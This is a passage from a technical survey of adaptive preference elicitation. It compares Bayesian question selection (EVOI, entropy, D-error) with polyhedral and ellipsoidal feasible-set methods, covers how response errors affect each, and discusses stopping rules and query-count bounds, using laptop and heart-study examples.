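½ (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) + Σ log(1 + e^(−γ w·a_t)),

which is a convex function, so the posterior has a single peak that a computer can find quickly. The second sum does a similar job to the barrier in the analytic-centre algorithm, since it penalises weights that contradict an answer. But the barrier becomes infinite at the edge of the feasible set, while this penalty only grows roughly in proportion to the contradiction. With γ = 10, take one weight vector that makes the chosen laptop better by 0.1 and another that makes it worse by 0.1. The answer multiplies the odds in favour of the former by 2.7, and a few answers in the other direction could undo that.

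### From Chajewska, Koller and Parr to current methods

In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues asked users about gambles and always chose the question with the highest expected value of information. Boutilier objected that they valued each question as if it were the last.

Much of the later work is about making these ideas fast enough for a live conversation. Guo and Sanner argued that a user won't wait more than a few seconds for a question, so they approximated the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They updated these distributions using a method adapted from TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. Independence is a strong assumption because it discards what an answer reveals about how two weights are related.

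In 2019, Sauré and Vielma combined the approach with the geometric methods used in market research. According to Bourdache and colleagues, Sauré and Vielma replaced the polyhedron with an ellipsoid that contains the weights with a stated probability, and updated it after each answer. Wei and colleagues describe the result as being as intuitive as the polyhedral method while also accounting for response error.

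Recent papers have also removed some of the approximations. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derive an exact formula for the one-step value of a comparison, which researchers had considered intractable. They work in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an unknown function, so they don't need to assume linear utility.

### Three ways to choose a question

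**Expected value of information.** If the questioner had to recommend an option now, the best choice would be the one with the highest expected utility. With linear utility that is the option with the highest E[w]·x, so the recommendation depends only on the posterior mean. A question q with possible answers r is worth

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) max over x of E[w·x | r] − max over x of E[w·x].

The sum is the expected utility of recommending an option after hearing the answer, and the last term is the expected utility of recommending one immediately. EVOI is never negative, and it is zero if the same option remains best whatever the person answers. A comparison has only two answers, so the sum has two terms. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this to compute the value of a comparison without random sampling.

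**Expected reduction in entropy.** Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. The expected reduction in the entropy of the weights equals the mutual information between the weights and the answer, which *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) writes in the more convenient form

I(q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is large when the questioner can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the weights were known. This matters when, for example, two laptops are identical: nobody can predict which one the buyer will pick, but the choice reveals nothing about the buyer's weights.

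With a fixed error rate, the subtracted term is the same for every pair with different utilities, so the best question is the one with equally likely answers. This is why the questioner in the laptop interview kept asking at the median. Each answer there provides 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit from an exact answer. With logit noise, the difference in utility between the options matters too. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of personalised vibration feedback, does a similar calculation using only the mean m and variance v of the difference in utility for each pair. It assumes normal noise instead of logistic. If m is zero and v equals the variance of the noise, the formula gives 0.28 bits.

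**Expected D-error.** This criterion looks for the question that leaves the smallest expected value of

D(q) = Σ P(r | q) det(Cov(w | r))^(1/d),

where Cov(w | r) is the covariance matrix of the weights after answer r and d is the number of free weights. If the weights sum to one, one of them has to be left out, because otherwise the determinant is always zero. The determinant is proportional to the square of the volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance matrix describes, so the criterion favours questions that shrink the ellipsoid.

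For a normal distribution of weights, an answer changes the spread in only one direction, and

det(Cov(w | r)) = det(Σ) × v_r / v,

where v_r is the variance of the utility difference after the answer. If m is zero and the answer is exact, v_r is 36% of v. With six free weights, D-error then falls by about 15%. When answers are noisy, a larger v makes the question more useful. The ideal pair therefore has m = 0 and a large v, which correspond to the choice balance and the long axis of the polyhedral method. The entropy of a normal distribution also depends only on the determinant, so D-error and entropy usually agree as long as the posterior stays close to normal.

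They can disagree when it doesn't. Suppose the shop stocks only laptops A and B, answers are exact, and records of earlier customers suggest four types: 50% have w1 = 0.3, 20% have 0.4, 15% have 0.6 and 15% have 1. The questioner may ask about any pair of laptops, including ones the shop doesn't sell, but the questions can split the types in only three ways.

| Tie at w1 = | Types separated | Entropy reduction (bits) | Expected D-error | EVOI |
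|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.3 from the rest | **1.00** | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.4 from 0.6 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.013 | **0.072** |
| 0.8 | 1 from the rest | 0.61 | **0.011** | 0.060 |

Each criterion favours a different question. Entropy favours the even split, although customers with w1 = 0.3 and w1 = 0.4 should both buy B. With only one free weight, D-error is the variance of that weight. Customers who care only about quality contribute most of that variance, so D-error favours the question that separates them from the rest. EVOI favours the cut at 0.5, where the better laptop changes from B to A.

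EVOI is the right criterion for a shop with a fixed stock, and Viappiani and Boutilier do not try to reduce uncertainty about utilities for its own sake. Entropy or D-error makes more sense when the goal is to estimate the weights themselves, as in the heart study.

### The best question is also the best shortlist

Online shops often show several products at once and learn from which one the customer clicks. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) shows that, if answers are exact, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best question with k options, as measured by one-step EVOI. This is surprising because a good shortlist contains products the customer would probably like, while a good question might seem to need an odd product that nobody would buy but that reveals a lot.

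For example, in the shop with laptops E, F and G, under a uniform prior, F has an expected utility of 0.60, and E and G each have 0.55. The value of a pair as a shortlist is the expected utility of whichever of the two laptops the customer prefers. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the shop's best recommendation after the customer says which one they prefer.

| Pair | Value as a shortlist | Value as a question |
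|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.664 | 0.721 |
| F and G | 0.664 | 0.721 |
| E and G | 0.725 | 0.725 |

E and G are the best pair by both measures, even though F is the best single recommendation. Picking the products with the highest individual scores is therefore a poor way to make a shortlist, because they may all suit the same customers.

The proof works by improving any question until it becomes a good shortlist. Take the question about E and F. If the customer picks E, the best recommendation is E. If the customer picks F, then w1 is below 0.571 and probably well below it, so the best recommendation is actually G. Now replace each laptop in the question by the recommendation it leads to, which gives E and G. In general:

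1. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist, since after the answer the shop can always recommend the option that the customer picked.
2. Replace each option in a question S by the best recommendation after that option is chosen, and call the new set T(S). As a shortlist, T(S) is worth at least as much as S is as a question. The shop would choose from T(S) using one answer, while a customer choosing directly from T(S) knows their own weights.
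3. Let S* be the best shortlist. It is worth at least as much as the shortlist T(S), and so at least as much as the question S, for every S.
4. By step 1, S* is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist. No question can therefore beat S*.

The argument holds for any form of utility function. It also shows that the best question never has to include a laptop the shop doesn't sell. This weakens the case for using hypothetical options, as the analytic-centre algorithm does, but only when the list of options is fixed and the next question is the last. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a similar theorem for feasible sets, using worst-case regret instead of expected utility.

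The theorem makes good questions easier to find, because a shortlist can be scored without working out a new recommendation for every answer. A greedy method is cheaper still. It starts with the best single option and repeatedly adds whichever option most improves the shortlist. Each addition helps less as the list grows, a property known as submodularity, and it follows that the greedy set achieves at least

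1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible value. That is 75% for pairs, and never below 63% for larger sets.

In the shop, the greedy method picks F and then E or G, for a shortlist value of 0.664, or 92% of the best. Used as a question, the greedy pair gains 0.121 over recommending F at once, and the best possible gain is 0.125. The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers the total value, not the gain from asking. The guaranteed 75% of 0.725 is 0.544, which is less than the 0.60 the shop gets by recommending F without a question.

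Noisy answers change the theorem a little. With a fixed error rate, it holds for sets of at most k options, rather than exactly k, because an extra option gives the customer another chance to pick something bad. With logit answers, the best shortlist is only nearly the best question. If two options differ in utility by z, the customer picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(γz)) and loses z. The expected loss, z/(1 + e^(γz)), never exceeds 0.279/γ because larger mistakes are less likely. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best pair to recommend falls short of the best question by at most this amount.

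With γ = 10 the bound is 0.028. A customer comparing two options whose utilities differ by that much would choose the better one only 57% of the time. The bound is less reassuring when answers are very noisy. In one of their examples with γ = 1, the best question raises expected utility by 0.020, while the best shortlist, used as a question, raises it by 0.005. The shortfall of 0.015 is far below the bound of 0.279, but it is three quarters of the best question's gain.

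### Looking more than one question ahead

EVOI measures the value of the next question as if it were the last, and Boutilier constructed an example in which this works badly. Six risky outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring ones, with utilities of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities of about 0.05, but the system doesn't know which two the user likes. It can choose an equal-chance gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

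If the system asks whether the user likes outcome 2 and the answer is yes, the user's pair is either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. The best gamble is worth 0.95 if it matches the user's pair and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.725, which is below the safe outcome's 0.75. A "no" leaves four possible pairs, which makes the average even lower. No single question can change the recommendation, so every question has an EVOI of zero and the one-step method recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. Yet two or three exact answers always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, a gain of 0.20. If each question reduces utility by 0.02, as in Boutilier's experiment, the questions subtract about 0.05 from that gain on average.

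Boutilier avoids the problem by modelling the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and the system either asks another question or makes its recommendation. If P is the current distribution over utility functions and c(q) is the cost of a question, the value of being in state P is, leaving out discounting,

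V(P) = max{ max over x of E[u(x)], max over q of [ −c(q) + Σ P(r | q) V(P_r) ] },

where P_r is the distribution after answer r. One-step EVOI replaces the V(P_r) on the right with the value of recommending immediately, and so leaves out any later questions.

This problem is hard to solve because P ranges over all possible distributions. Boutilier approximated V with quadratic functions, and his system solved the seven-outcome example. But it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and he called the results preliminary.

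Wang and colleagues score each question by how much they expect it to reduce the posterior variance, and aim for the largest total reduction over a fixed number of questions. Searching every possible interview is infeasible, because ten alternatives form 45 pairs, and eight questions about different pairs, with two possible answers each, allow more than 10¹⁵ interviews. The researchers therefore use Monte Carlo tree search to plan only from the current point in the interview.

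The search builds a tree with the answers so far at its root. In each round it follows the branches with the best results so far, adds a new question, simulates the rest of the interview, and credits the resulting reduction in variance to every question along the path. When time runs out, the system asks the question at the root with the highest average reduction. The reductions at successive steps add up to the starting variance minus the final variance, so a question that reduces variance only a little by itself can still be chosen if it leads to a later question that reduces it more.

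In simulations with six to ten alternatives and two to five criteria, the tree search left less uncertainty than six other methods, including one-step and two-step rules. Its lead grew in most settings as interviews lengthened from two questions to eight. This is decent evidence that planning ahead helps when the aim is to learn the preferences themselves, but the simulations measured only the remaining uncertainty, not the quality of the final recommendation. Wu and Gardner found that their exact one-step rule often beat existing rules on benchmark problems, but they also describe a case where it does poorly. Looking one step ahead is probably adequate for most interviews, but it is risky when there is a safe option that no single answer can displace.

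### When to stop

Comparing every pair among 15 alternatives would take 105 judgements, as *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* points out, so any practical method has to stop early. A Bayesian questioner can base the decision on the expected loss from recommending now:

L = E[max over y of w·y] − max over x of E[w·x].

Chajewska and colleagues stop asking questions when the expected utility loss, L, falls below a preset threshold. L is also the most expected utility that any series of questions could add, because knowing the weights perfectly would add exactly L. If the burden of answering one question outweighs a gain of L, stopping is right however far ahead the questioner plans.

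A test that takes less computation compares the burden of a question with its one-step EVOI. Suppose the customer in the shop with E, F and G has just said that w1 is below 0.5, with 90% accuracy. The shop's best recommendation is G, with an expected utility of 0.69, and L is 0.039. The question at the median, 0.278, would provide the most information about w1, but its EVOI is only about 0.0001, because even the answer "above" would leave F and G with almost equal expected utility. The best question is a direct comparison of F and G, with an EVOI of 0.012.

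If a question costs 0.01, the shop should ask it, and if a question costs 0.04, it should recommend G instead. Between 0.012 and 0.039, the shop should stop according to the one-step test, but it could confirm this only by planning further ahead. If the shop asks and the customer correctly picks G over F, the expected loss falls to 0.005.

Bourdache and colleagues adapt minimax regret to a posterior with a related measure. The expected regret of x against a rival y is E[max(0, w·y − w·x)], and they recommend the option whose expected regret against its strongest rival is smallest. They stop when this smallest value falls below a threshold, such as a set percentage of its starting value. Until then, each question compares the recommended option with its strongest rival. In the shop, the next question under this rule would compare G with E, whose expected advantage over G is larger than F's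 because the customer's first answer might have been a mistake. That question has an EVOI of 0.009, slightly less than that of comparing G with F.

The system can also let the customer decide when to stop answering questions. If the best question is also the best shortlist, every question is a reasonable set of recommendations. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, argue that in that case the system doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending. The customer can keep answering or buy one of the laptops on the screen.

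## How wrong answers affect each approach

As Toubia and colleagues pointed out in 2007, a cutting-plane method is Bayesian updating with a response model in which every answer is correct. This is why one wrong answer does much more harm to a feasible set than to a posterior.

### The feasible set as a posterior

Suppose that every weight vector in the initial feasible set P₀ is equally likely, and let P_q be the part of P₀ that fits the first q answers. If people never make mistakes, those answers have probability 1 for a weight vector inside P_q and probability 0 for any other. By Bayes' rule,

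p(w | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × p(w) = 1 × 1/|P₀| if w is in P_q, and 0 × 1/|P₀| if it is not,

where |P₀| is the volume of P₀. The posterior is therefore constant on P_q and zero everywhere else, which makes it the uniform distribution on the feasible set.

Feasible-set methods don't have to assume a uniform prior, since the certificate doesn't depend on it. It is harder for them to avoid assuming the response model, which sets the probability of every rejected weight vector to zero, where it stays whatever the later answers are.

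### One wrong answer

Suppose the laptop buyer, whose true w1 is 0.3, misreads the first comparison and picks laptop A over laptop B, which wrongly implies that w1 is above 0.5. The buyer answers every later question correctly. The table shows two methods. One cuts the feasible interval at its midpoint, and the other assumes that answers are 90% accurate and places each question at the posterior median. The two methods compare different pairs after the first question.

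| Answers so far | Feasible interval | Midpoint | Posterior probability that w1 is below 0.5 | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong | 0.5 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.10 | 0.722 |
| then 1 correct | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.18 | 0.599 |
| then 2 correct | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.32 | 0.530 |
| then 3 correct | 0.5 to 0.563 | 0.531 | 0.58 | 0.429 |
| then 4 correct | 0.5 to 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.92 | 0.238 |
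| then 5 correct | 0.5 to 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.85 | 0.344 |

After a wrong first answer, the cutting-plane estimate moves towards 0.5 and never reaches the true value of 0.3, however long the interview lasts. After five answers, the certified maximum error is 0.016, but the real error is 0.216. The Bayesian method needs three correct answers before the half of the range containing 0.3 becomes the more probable one, and its estimate can then approach 0.3. The mistake still makes those three answers less useful than they would have been if the first had been right.

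Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent about 75–85% of the time on average. If someone picks the better option with probability p and makes mistakes independently, they answer a repeated question the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)². A consistency of 75–85% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 85–92%. At 90% accuracy, the chance of answering five questions without a mistake is 59%, and the chance of answering 30 without one is 4%.

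The timing of the mistake matters a great deal. If the buyer's only wrong answer is to the fourth question of the original interview, where the laptops tie at 0.3125, the estimate gets stuck at 0.3125, a lasting error of just 0.0125. With logit choice and γ = 10, the buyer gets that question wrong 48% of the time and the first question wrong 17% of the time. The most common mistakes therefore do the least damage, which helps methods that use feasible sets. This pattern doesn't hold for misclicks, which are as likely on the first question as on the last. Toubia and colleagues also describe the polyhedral method as most sensitive to errors in the early choices.

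### Why the questioner doesn't notice

In the cutting-plane approach, some weight vector always fits all the answers, even when one of them is wrong. Every cut passes through the interior of the current feasible set, so some weights remain whichever option the person picks. Later answers therefore never contradict the mistake, and the set keeps shrinking, which can look like progress.

Asking about A and B a second time would probably expose the mistake. But under the cutting-plane approach, repeating the question appears pointless because every weight still in the feasible set implies the same answer. The Bayesian approach returns to such questions without any special rule. After three correct answers, the median falls to 0.429, and the next question is about a pair of laptops whose ranking is already settled according to the feasible set.

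The mistake also affects which questions come next. Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, regard this as a general danger of adaptive questionnaires. In the cutting-plane interview, all the questions after the mistake have ties between 0.5 and 0.75. Applying Bayes' rule to the first five answers after the interview, assuming 90% accuracy, gives a 61% probability that w1 is below 0.5, so the answers contain evidence of the mistake that the feasible set had discarded. But changing the estimation method afterwards only partly corrects the problem, because no question had a tie below 0.5 and the answers therefore can't show where in that range the weight lies.

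### A margin on every cut

The simplest repair is the margin δ that Zilberstein and colleagues put on each cut. To keep the true weight in the set after the buyer's wrong first answer, the margin must be at least 0.16, the difference in utility between A and B. For these pairs of laptops, that moves each cut by 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. All the weights within 0.2 of the true one then stay in the set even if every answer is correct, so the interval can't become narrower than 0.4 and the questioner can report very little about the true weight.

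With δ = 0.01, the heart study's setting, each cut would move by only 0.0125, and the buyer's mistake would do almost as much damage as before. People's errors seem to exceed this margin. On the study's check questions, the learned weights contradicted 18% of participants' clear preferences by more than 0.01, although errors in the weights account for some of these contradictions. The study's noise tests don't measure the effect of misclicks, because the simulated people pick the worse option only when the difference in utility is at most δ.

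The margin can also be calculated from the answers. Abernethy and colleagues describe a version of the polyhedral estimate that uses the smallest margin at which some weight vector fits every answer. If one answer puts w1 above 0.5 and another puts it below 0.4, the smallest margin is 0.04 and the only value of w1 that fits is 0.45. This is a sensible compromise when someone else has chosen the questions. But when every question cuts through the current set, the smallest margin is always zero, so the method offers no protection against wrong answers.

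Margins add up when an algorithm draws a conclusion from several answers at once. If a person ranks ten profiles and each neighbouring pair may be in the wrong order by δ, the top profile may be worse than the bottom one by 9δ. Zilberstein and colleagues face this problem in the sieving algorithm that takes over when 30 cuts are not enough. It has the person sort a sample of candidate profiles, then discards any candidate x that the sorted order proves to be no better than the current best, y. The proof consists of writing

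y − x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + a,

where each d_i is a profile in the sorted order minus the one just below it, the coefficients c_i are not negative, and a has no negative entries. If every comparison is right, every term on the right adds utility or leaves it unchanged, so y is at least as good as x. If comparisons can be wrong by δ, the term c_i d_i can subtract as much as c_i δ.

The noise-tolerant version accepts a proof only if the coefficients add up to at most B. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a discarded x then satisfies

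utility of x ≤ utility of y + ε_env + Bδ,

where ε_env is how far y − x may be from an exact sum of this kind. The possible loss from discarding x grows in proportion to B, and without a cap a tiny error in the answers could become an arbitrarily large error in the conclusion. A low cap has its own cost: fewer candidates qualify for removal in each round, and the algorithm's original bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

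The bound is not very tight for estimating weights. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, discarding one candidate can reduce utility by 0.01 even if ε_env is zero. For weights of length one, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of √0.02, or about 0.14, almost three times the study's target of 0.05.

### Letting some answers be wrong

A margin allows for many small mistakes but no large ones. In 2013, Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed a method that instead allows a few answers to be wrong by any amount. As Sauré and Vielma describe it in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, the questioner chooses a fraction ρ, and after k answers a weight vector stays in the set if it contradicts at most ρk of them.

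With ρ = 0.2, ρk is 0.8 after the first four answers of the cutting-plane interview, so no reversal is allowed and the interval is 0.5 to 0.563. The fifth answer raises ρk to 1, which allows one reversal. Every weight below 0.5 contradicts only the first answer, so all of these weights become feasible again and the interval widens to 0 to 0.563. A feasible set that allows reversals can therefore grow as well as shrink. A cut at the middle of the new interval, 0.28, would return the interview to the range that the mistaken answer had excluded.

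The returning weights are also the method's main drawback. Five answers have left an interval more than half as wide as the original, because any one of them might be the wrong one. With more attributes, the set becomes a union of many polyhedra, one for each choice of answers to reverse. For 30 answers and ρ = 0.1, there are 4,526 such choices. This union has no obvious longest axis, and Bertsimas and O'Hair select questions by choice balance alone.

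The certificate holds as long as the share of wrong answers stays within ρ. Setting ρ to the expected error rate isn't enough, because a person who is 90% accurate makes at most one mistake in ten answers only 74% of the time, and at most two 93% of the time. A questioner who wants a reliable certificate therefore has to allow for considerably more mistakes than expected, and accept the wider set that results.

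### Replacing the boundary with a penalty

Abernethy and colleagues give up the feasible set altogether. Let z_i be the chosen option minus the rejected one in question i. Their 2008 method estimates the weights by minimising

Σ (1 − z_i·w)² + λ|w|².

A weight vector that contradicts an answer incurs a penalty, but remains available. The second term favours small weights and prevents the estimate from bending too far to fit every answer. The minimum has an explicit formula,

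ŵ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀ1,

where the rows of the matrix Z are the differences z_i, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The next question follows the same two principles as the polyhedral method. The options tie at ŵ, and the difference between them points in the direction in which the loss is flattest, which is the direction that earlier questions have explored least.

For the buyer's first five answers and λ = 1/5, the formula gives weights in the ratio 0.06 to 0.57, or w1 = 0.10, so the four correct answers outweigh the wrong one. This estimate is only slightly closer to 0.3 than the cutting-plane estimate of 0.516, but no boundary prevents later answers from correcting it. Abernethy and colleagues show that the polyhedral estimate is a limiting case of the same kind of trade-off, in which fitting the answers has absolute priority over keeping the weights simple. In a simulation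 they ran with noisy answers, polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions, while their own estimates kept improving.

This approach gives up the certificate because it keeps no set of possible weight vectors, and so has no diameter to measure. The questioner also has to choose λ, which controls the penalty on large weights, before seeing how careless the person is. Abernethy and colleagues set λ to 1/n after n questions so that the penalty fades as answers accumulate, and they expect a larger λ to work better when people make more mistakes. The squared term, a little oddly, treats each choice as a report that the utility difference was exactly 1. A weight vector that implies a difference of 3 in favour of the chosen option therefore incurs the same penalty as one that implies a difference of 1 against it.

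The formula also gives the posterior mean of a Bayesian model that has a normal prior and treats every choice as a noisy measurement of a utility difference of 1. Adding a penalty to a feasible-set method therefore brings it closer to a Bayesian method, with a prior and a response model.

### Mixtures of polyhedra

Toubia and colleagues took the Bayesian route openly in 2007. They kept the polyhedra and replaced the response model with a fixed probability of a correct answer. If that probability is 90% and the cut halves the set, the posterior after one answer is

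0.8 × (uniform on the half that fits the answer) + 0.2 × (uniform on the whole set).

This is another form of the posterior from the laptop interview, with density 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.8 on the favoured half and 0.2 on the other. One can read it as trusting the answer with probability 0.8 and ignoring it with probability 0.2. For an answer with accuracy p, the probability of trusting it is 2p − 1 rather than p, because ignoring the answer still leaves the favoured half with a 50% chance.

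After q answers, the mixture has one polyhedron for every subset of answers that the questioner might trust. A subset of size s gets the weight 0.8^s × 0.2^(q−s), and empty polyhedra get zero weight. The estimate is the weighted average of the polyhedra's analytic centres. The questioner chooses a direction for the next cut by finding the line that best matches the longest axes of all the polyhedra, weighted in the same way. A population prior can also be represented as a mixture of polyhedra before the first answer.

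The number of subsets of answers doubles with each question and reaches 65,536 after 16 questions, so in long interviews Toubia and colleagues work through the polyhedra from heaviest to lightest until time runs out. With 90% accuracy, the heaviest polyhedra are those built on the assumption that almost every answer is correct. This shortcut therefore works well when the person makes few mistakes, but it is likely to drop the right polyhedron when they make several.

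The polyhedra's weights are approximate. They would be exact if every answer halved every polyhedron in the mixture. In the laptop example, though, the questions that halve the interval from 0.5 to 1 hardly cut the polyhedron that omits the first answer. After five answers, that polyhedron still runs from 0 to 0.531. Exact updating would give it about twice the weight of the polyhedron that uses all five answers, but the approximate formula gives it only a quarter as much weight as the other. For the five cutting-plane answers, the approximate probability that w1 is below 0.5 is therefore 19%, compared with 61% from exact updating. The method can still recover once it asks a question with a tie below 0.5, because a correct answer then empties the polyhedra that include both that answer and the first one. But it recovers more slowly than it would with exact updating.

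Toubia and colleagues chose a constant error rate because it keeps the posterior a mixture of polyhedra. They took the rate from a pretest and found that predictions changed little over a wide range of rates.

### The ellipsoidal method

Sauré and Vielma keep the logit response model but replace the polyhedra with ellipsoids, the contours of a normal prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. After each answer, they approximate the posterior by the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

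Computing that mean and covariance would normally require integrating over all the weights at once. The method avoids this because each answer depends on the weights only through one number, the utility difference z·w, where z is again the chosen option minus the rejected one. The update has three steps.

1. Compute the expected utility difference m = z·μ and its standard deviation s = √(zᵀΣz). Before the answer, z·w equals m + sT, where T is a standard normal variable.
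2. The answer multiplies the density of T by 1/(1 + e^(−m − sT)). Find the new mean e and variance V of T by integrating over this single variable.
3. Move the centre to μ + (e/s)Σz, and change the covariance matrix to Σ − ((1 − V)/s²) Σz zᵀΣ.

In the Bayesian approach, an answer moves the ellipsoid towards the weights that favour the chosen option and makes it thinner in one direction, but rules out no weights. The laptop buyer example uses a normal prior for w1 with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, γ = 10, and questions about laptops that tie at the current mean. The wrong first answer raises the estimate to 0.65. Four correct answers then lower it to 0.54, 0.46, 0.39 and 0.34, with a final standard deviation of 0.12.

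The same two numbers decide which question to ask. Sauré and Vielma prove that the expected D-error after a question is

det(Σ)^(1/d) × g(m, s),

where g is a function that the questioner can tabulate in advance. Nothing else about the two options matters. As with exact answers, D-error favours an m close to zero and a large s, the counterparts of choice balance and the longest axis. The polyhedral method pursued both aims without a rule for trading one off against the other, and g provides the rule.

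With real products the two aims often conflict. Sauré and Vielma also give an approximation in which a question multiplies the volume of the ellipsoid by

(1 + s²/(2 + 2 cosh m))^(−1/2).

A perfectly balanced question with s = 1 reduces the volume by 11%. A question with s = 2 and an expected utility difference of 1 has a more predictable answer but reduces the volume by 25%, so requiring choice balance would mean choosing the worse question.

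Unlike a feasible set, the ellipsoidal method requires the questioner to assume a normal prior with a known mean and covariance. A normal prior gives some probability to negative weights even when everyone agrees that more of an attribute is better. The method also adds a small error each time it replaces the true posterior with a normal one. It produces a region that contains the weights with a stated probability if the model is right, but it provides no certificate.

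Logit choice is also vulnerable to misclicks. Suppose the chosen laptop is better by 0.5 under one weight vector and worse by 0.5 under another. With γ = 10, the answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first vector by 148. If the choice was a misclick, it may take many correct answers to offset it. A model with a fixed accuracy of 90% would multiply the odds by only 9. A response model protects against the kinds of mistake it describes, so an analyst who expects both misclicks and mistakes on close calls should probably model both.

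### Random mistakes and consistent bias

All the Bayesian calculations so far treat mistakes as independent. Chen and Liu list limited attention, changes of mood and misperceiving the question as causes of response error, and independence is a fair first approximation for these causes. When mistakes are independent, asking more questions helps. If a buyer answers a question correctly 90% of the time and is asked it three times, the majority answer is correct 97% of the time.

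A consistent bias misleads both approaches, and repeating questions does not reveal it. Suppose the page shows the price in large red type, and the buyer answers every question as if w1 were 0.2 instead of 0.3. The answers agree with each other, so the feasible interval and the posterior both narrow around 0.2. Asking each question three times would produce the same answer each time. High consistency on repeated questions, of the kind Chen and Liu cite, is therefore evidence against random mistakes but not against bias.

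Allowing for a fraction of wrong answers doesn't help much either. The buyer is wrong only about pairs whose tie point lies between 0.2 and 0.3, but an adaptive questioner soon asks mostly about those pairs. With midpoint cuts, three of the first six answers are wrong, which is well above an allowance of 20%.

A margin does better here because it makes no assumption about how mistakes are related. The bias changes the utility difference between two laptops in this family by 0.08, so with δ = 0.08 the true weight stays in the set however many answers the bias affects. The interval can't become narrower than 0.2, but that width accurately reflects the limits of what a biased interview can reveal. However, the questioner has to know the size of the bias to set the margin, and can't learn it from the answers.

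Chen and Liu distinguish response error from inconsistency that arises because utility depends on circumstances. Someone may care more about quality when buying a laptop for work than when buying one for a child. A method that assumes one fixed weight vector treats the difference as noise and tends to settle on weights in between, which may suit neither purchase. Asking about the two purchases separately works better. To reduce bias caused by presentation, the questioner can vary the column order or page style between questions. This turns at least part of the bias into random error, which a response model can handle.

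## How many queries are needed

For exact answers, a counting argument gives the minimum number of queries any method needs, and some methods also have a proven maximum. These bounds help the questioner judge how long an interview might take before it starts. The certificate in the heart study can't do this, because the questioner only obtains it once the feasible set is small enough.

### A minimum for every method

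Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a method which always estimates the weights to within ε sometimes needs on the order of d log(1/ε) questions. The proof compares the number of possible interviews with the number of people the method has to tell apart.

1. With three possible answers per question, Q questions produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers. Two people who give the same sequence get the same estimate.
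2. Choose a collection of weight vectors in which any two are more than 2ε apart. Weights that sum to one fill a region of d − 1 dimensions, so the collection can contain at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, where c doesn't depend on ε.
3. If 3^Q is smaller than this number, two of the vectors lead to the same sequence and the same estimate. No estimate can be within ε of both.
4. Therefore 3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1), so Q is at least (d − 1) log₃(1/ε) plus a constant.

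For the heart study's six attributes and ε = 0.05, ignoring the constant, this gives 5 × log₃ 20, or about 14 three-way answers. With two-way answers it gives 5 × log₂ 20, or about 22.

A variant of the argument gives the constant. Each sequence of answers leads to one estimate, which is good enough only for people whose weights lie within ε of it, so the balls of radius ε around all the estimates must cover every possible weight vector. For six weights scaled to length one and ε = 0.05, dividing the volumes shows that at least 294,000 balls are needed, and so at least 19 two-way answers. For weights that sum to one, the same ε is a looser target, so the minimum falls to 14 answers.

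Exact ties don't reduce these minimums. A tie occurs only when the true weights lie on the boundary between two options, and the set of all such weights has zero volume. The 2^Q answer sequences without ties therefore still have to cover almost all of the weight space.

Participants in the heart study answered about 40 questions on average, roughly twice the minimum for their target.

### Why halving the volume is not enough

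One strategy is to remove about half of the feasible set with each question. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that a flat cut through the centroid (centre of mass) of a convex set leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63%, on either side. With five free weights the limit is 60%, so 15 such cuts leave less than 0.05% of the original volume.

The set can nevertheless stay almost as long as it was. If we halve the width of the earlier rectangle, 0.4 long and 0.1 wide, 15 times, the remaining strip is 0.000003 wide and still 0.4 long. Its volume is now close to zero, but weight vectors at opposite ends are almost as far apart as before, so the certified error has barely changed.

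Published statements about convergence appear to conflict because they concern two different problems. Atkinson and Vaidya proved in 1995 that their analytic-centre method finishes after a bounded number of cuts. Zilberstein and colleagues base their elicitation algorithm on that method but state that they have no bound in advance, and Wei and colleagues describe the convergence of the 2004 polyhedral method as an open question.

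Atkinson and Vaidya's method searches for any point in a target region that contains a small ball. Whenever it tries a point outside the region, it receives a plane that separates that point from the whole region. No cut passes through the ball, so the remaining set can't become thinner than the ball, and the search has to end. In preference elicitation, the target is a single weight vector. The person's answer shows which side of the cut that vector is on, but the cut may pass through even a tiny ball around it, so the remaining set can keep getting thinner while staying long.

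The 1995 proof also relies on dropping cuts that have become unimportant, whereas the heart study's barrier keeps a term for every answer.

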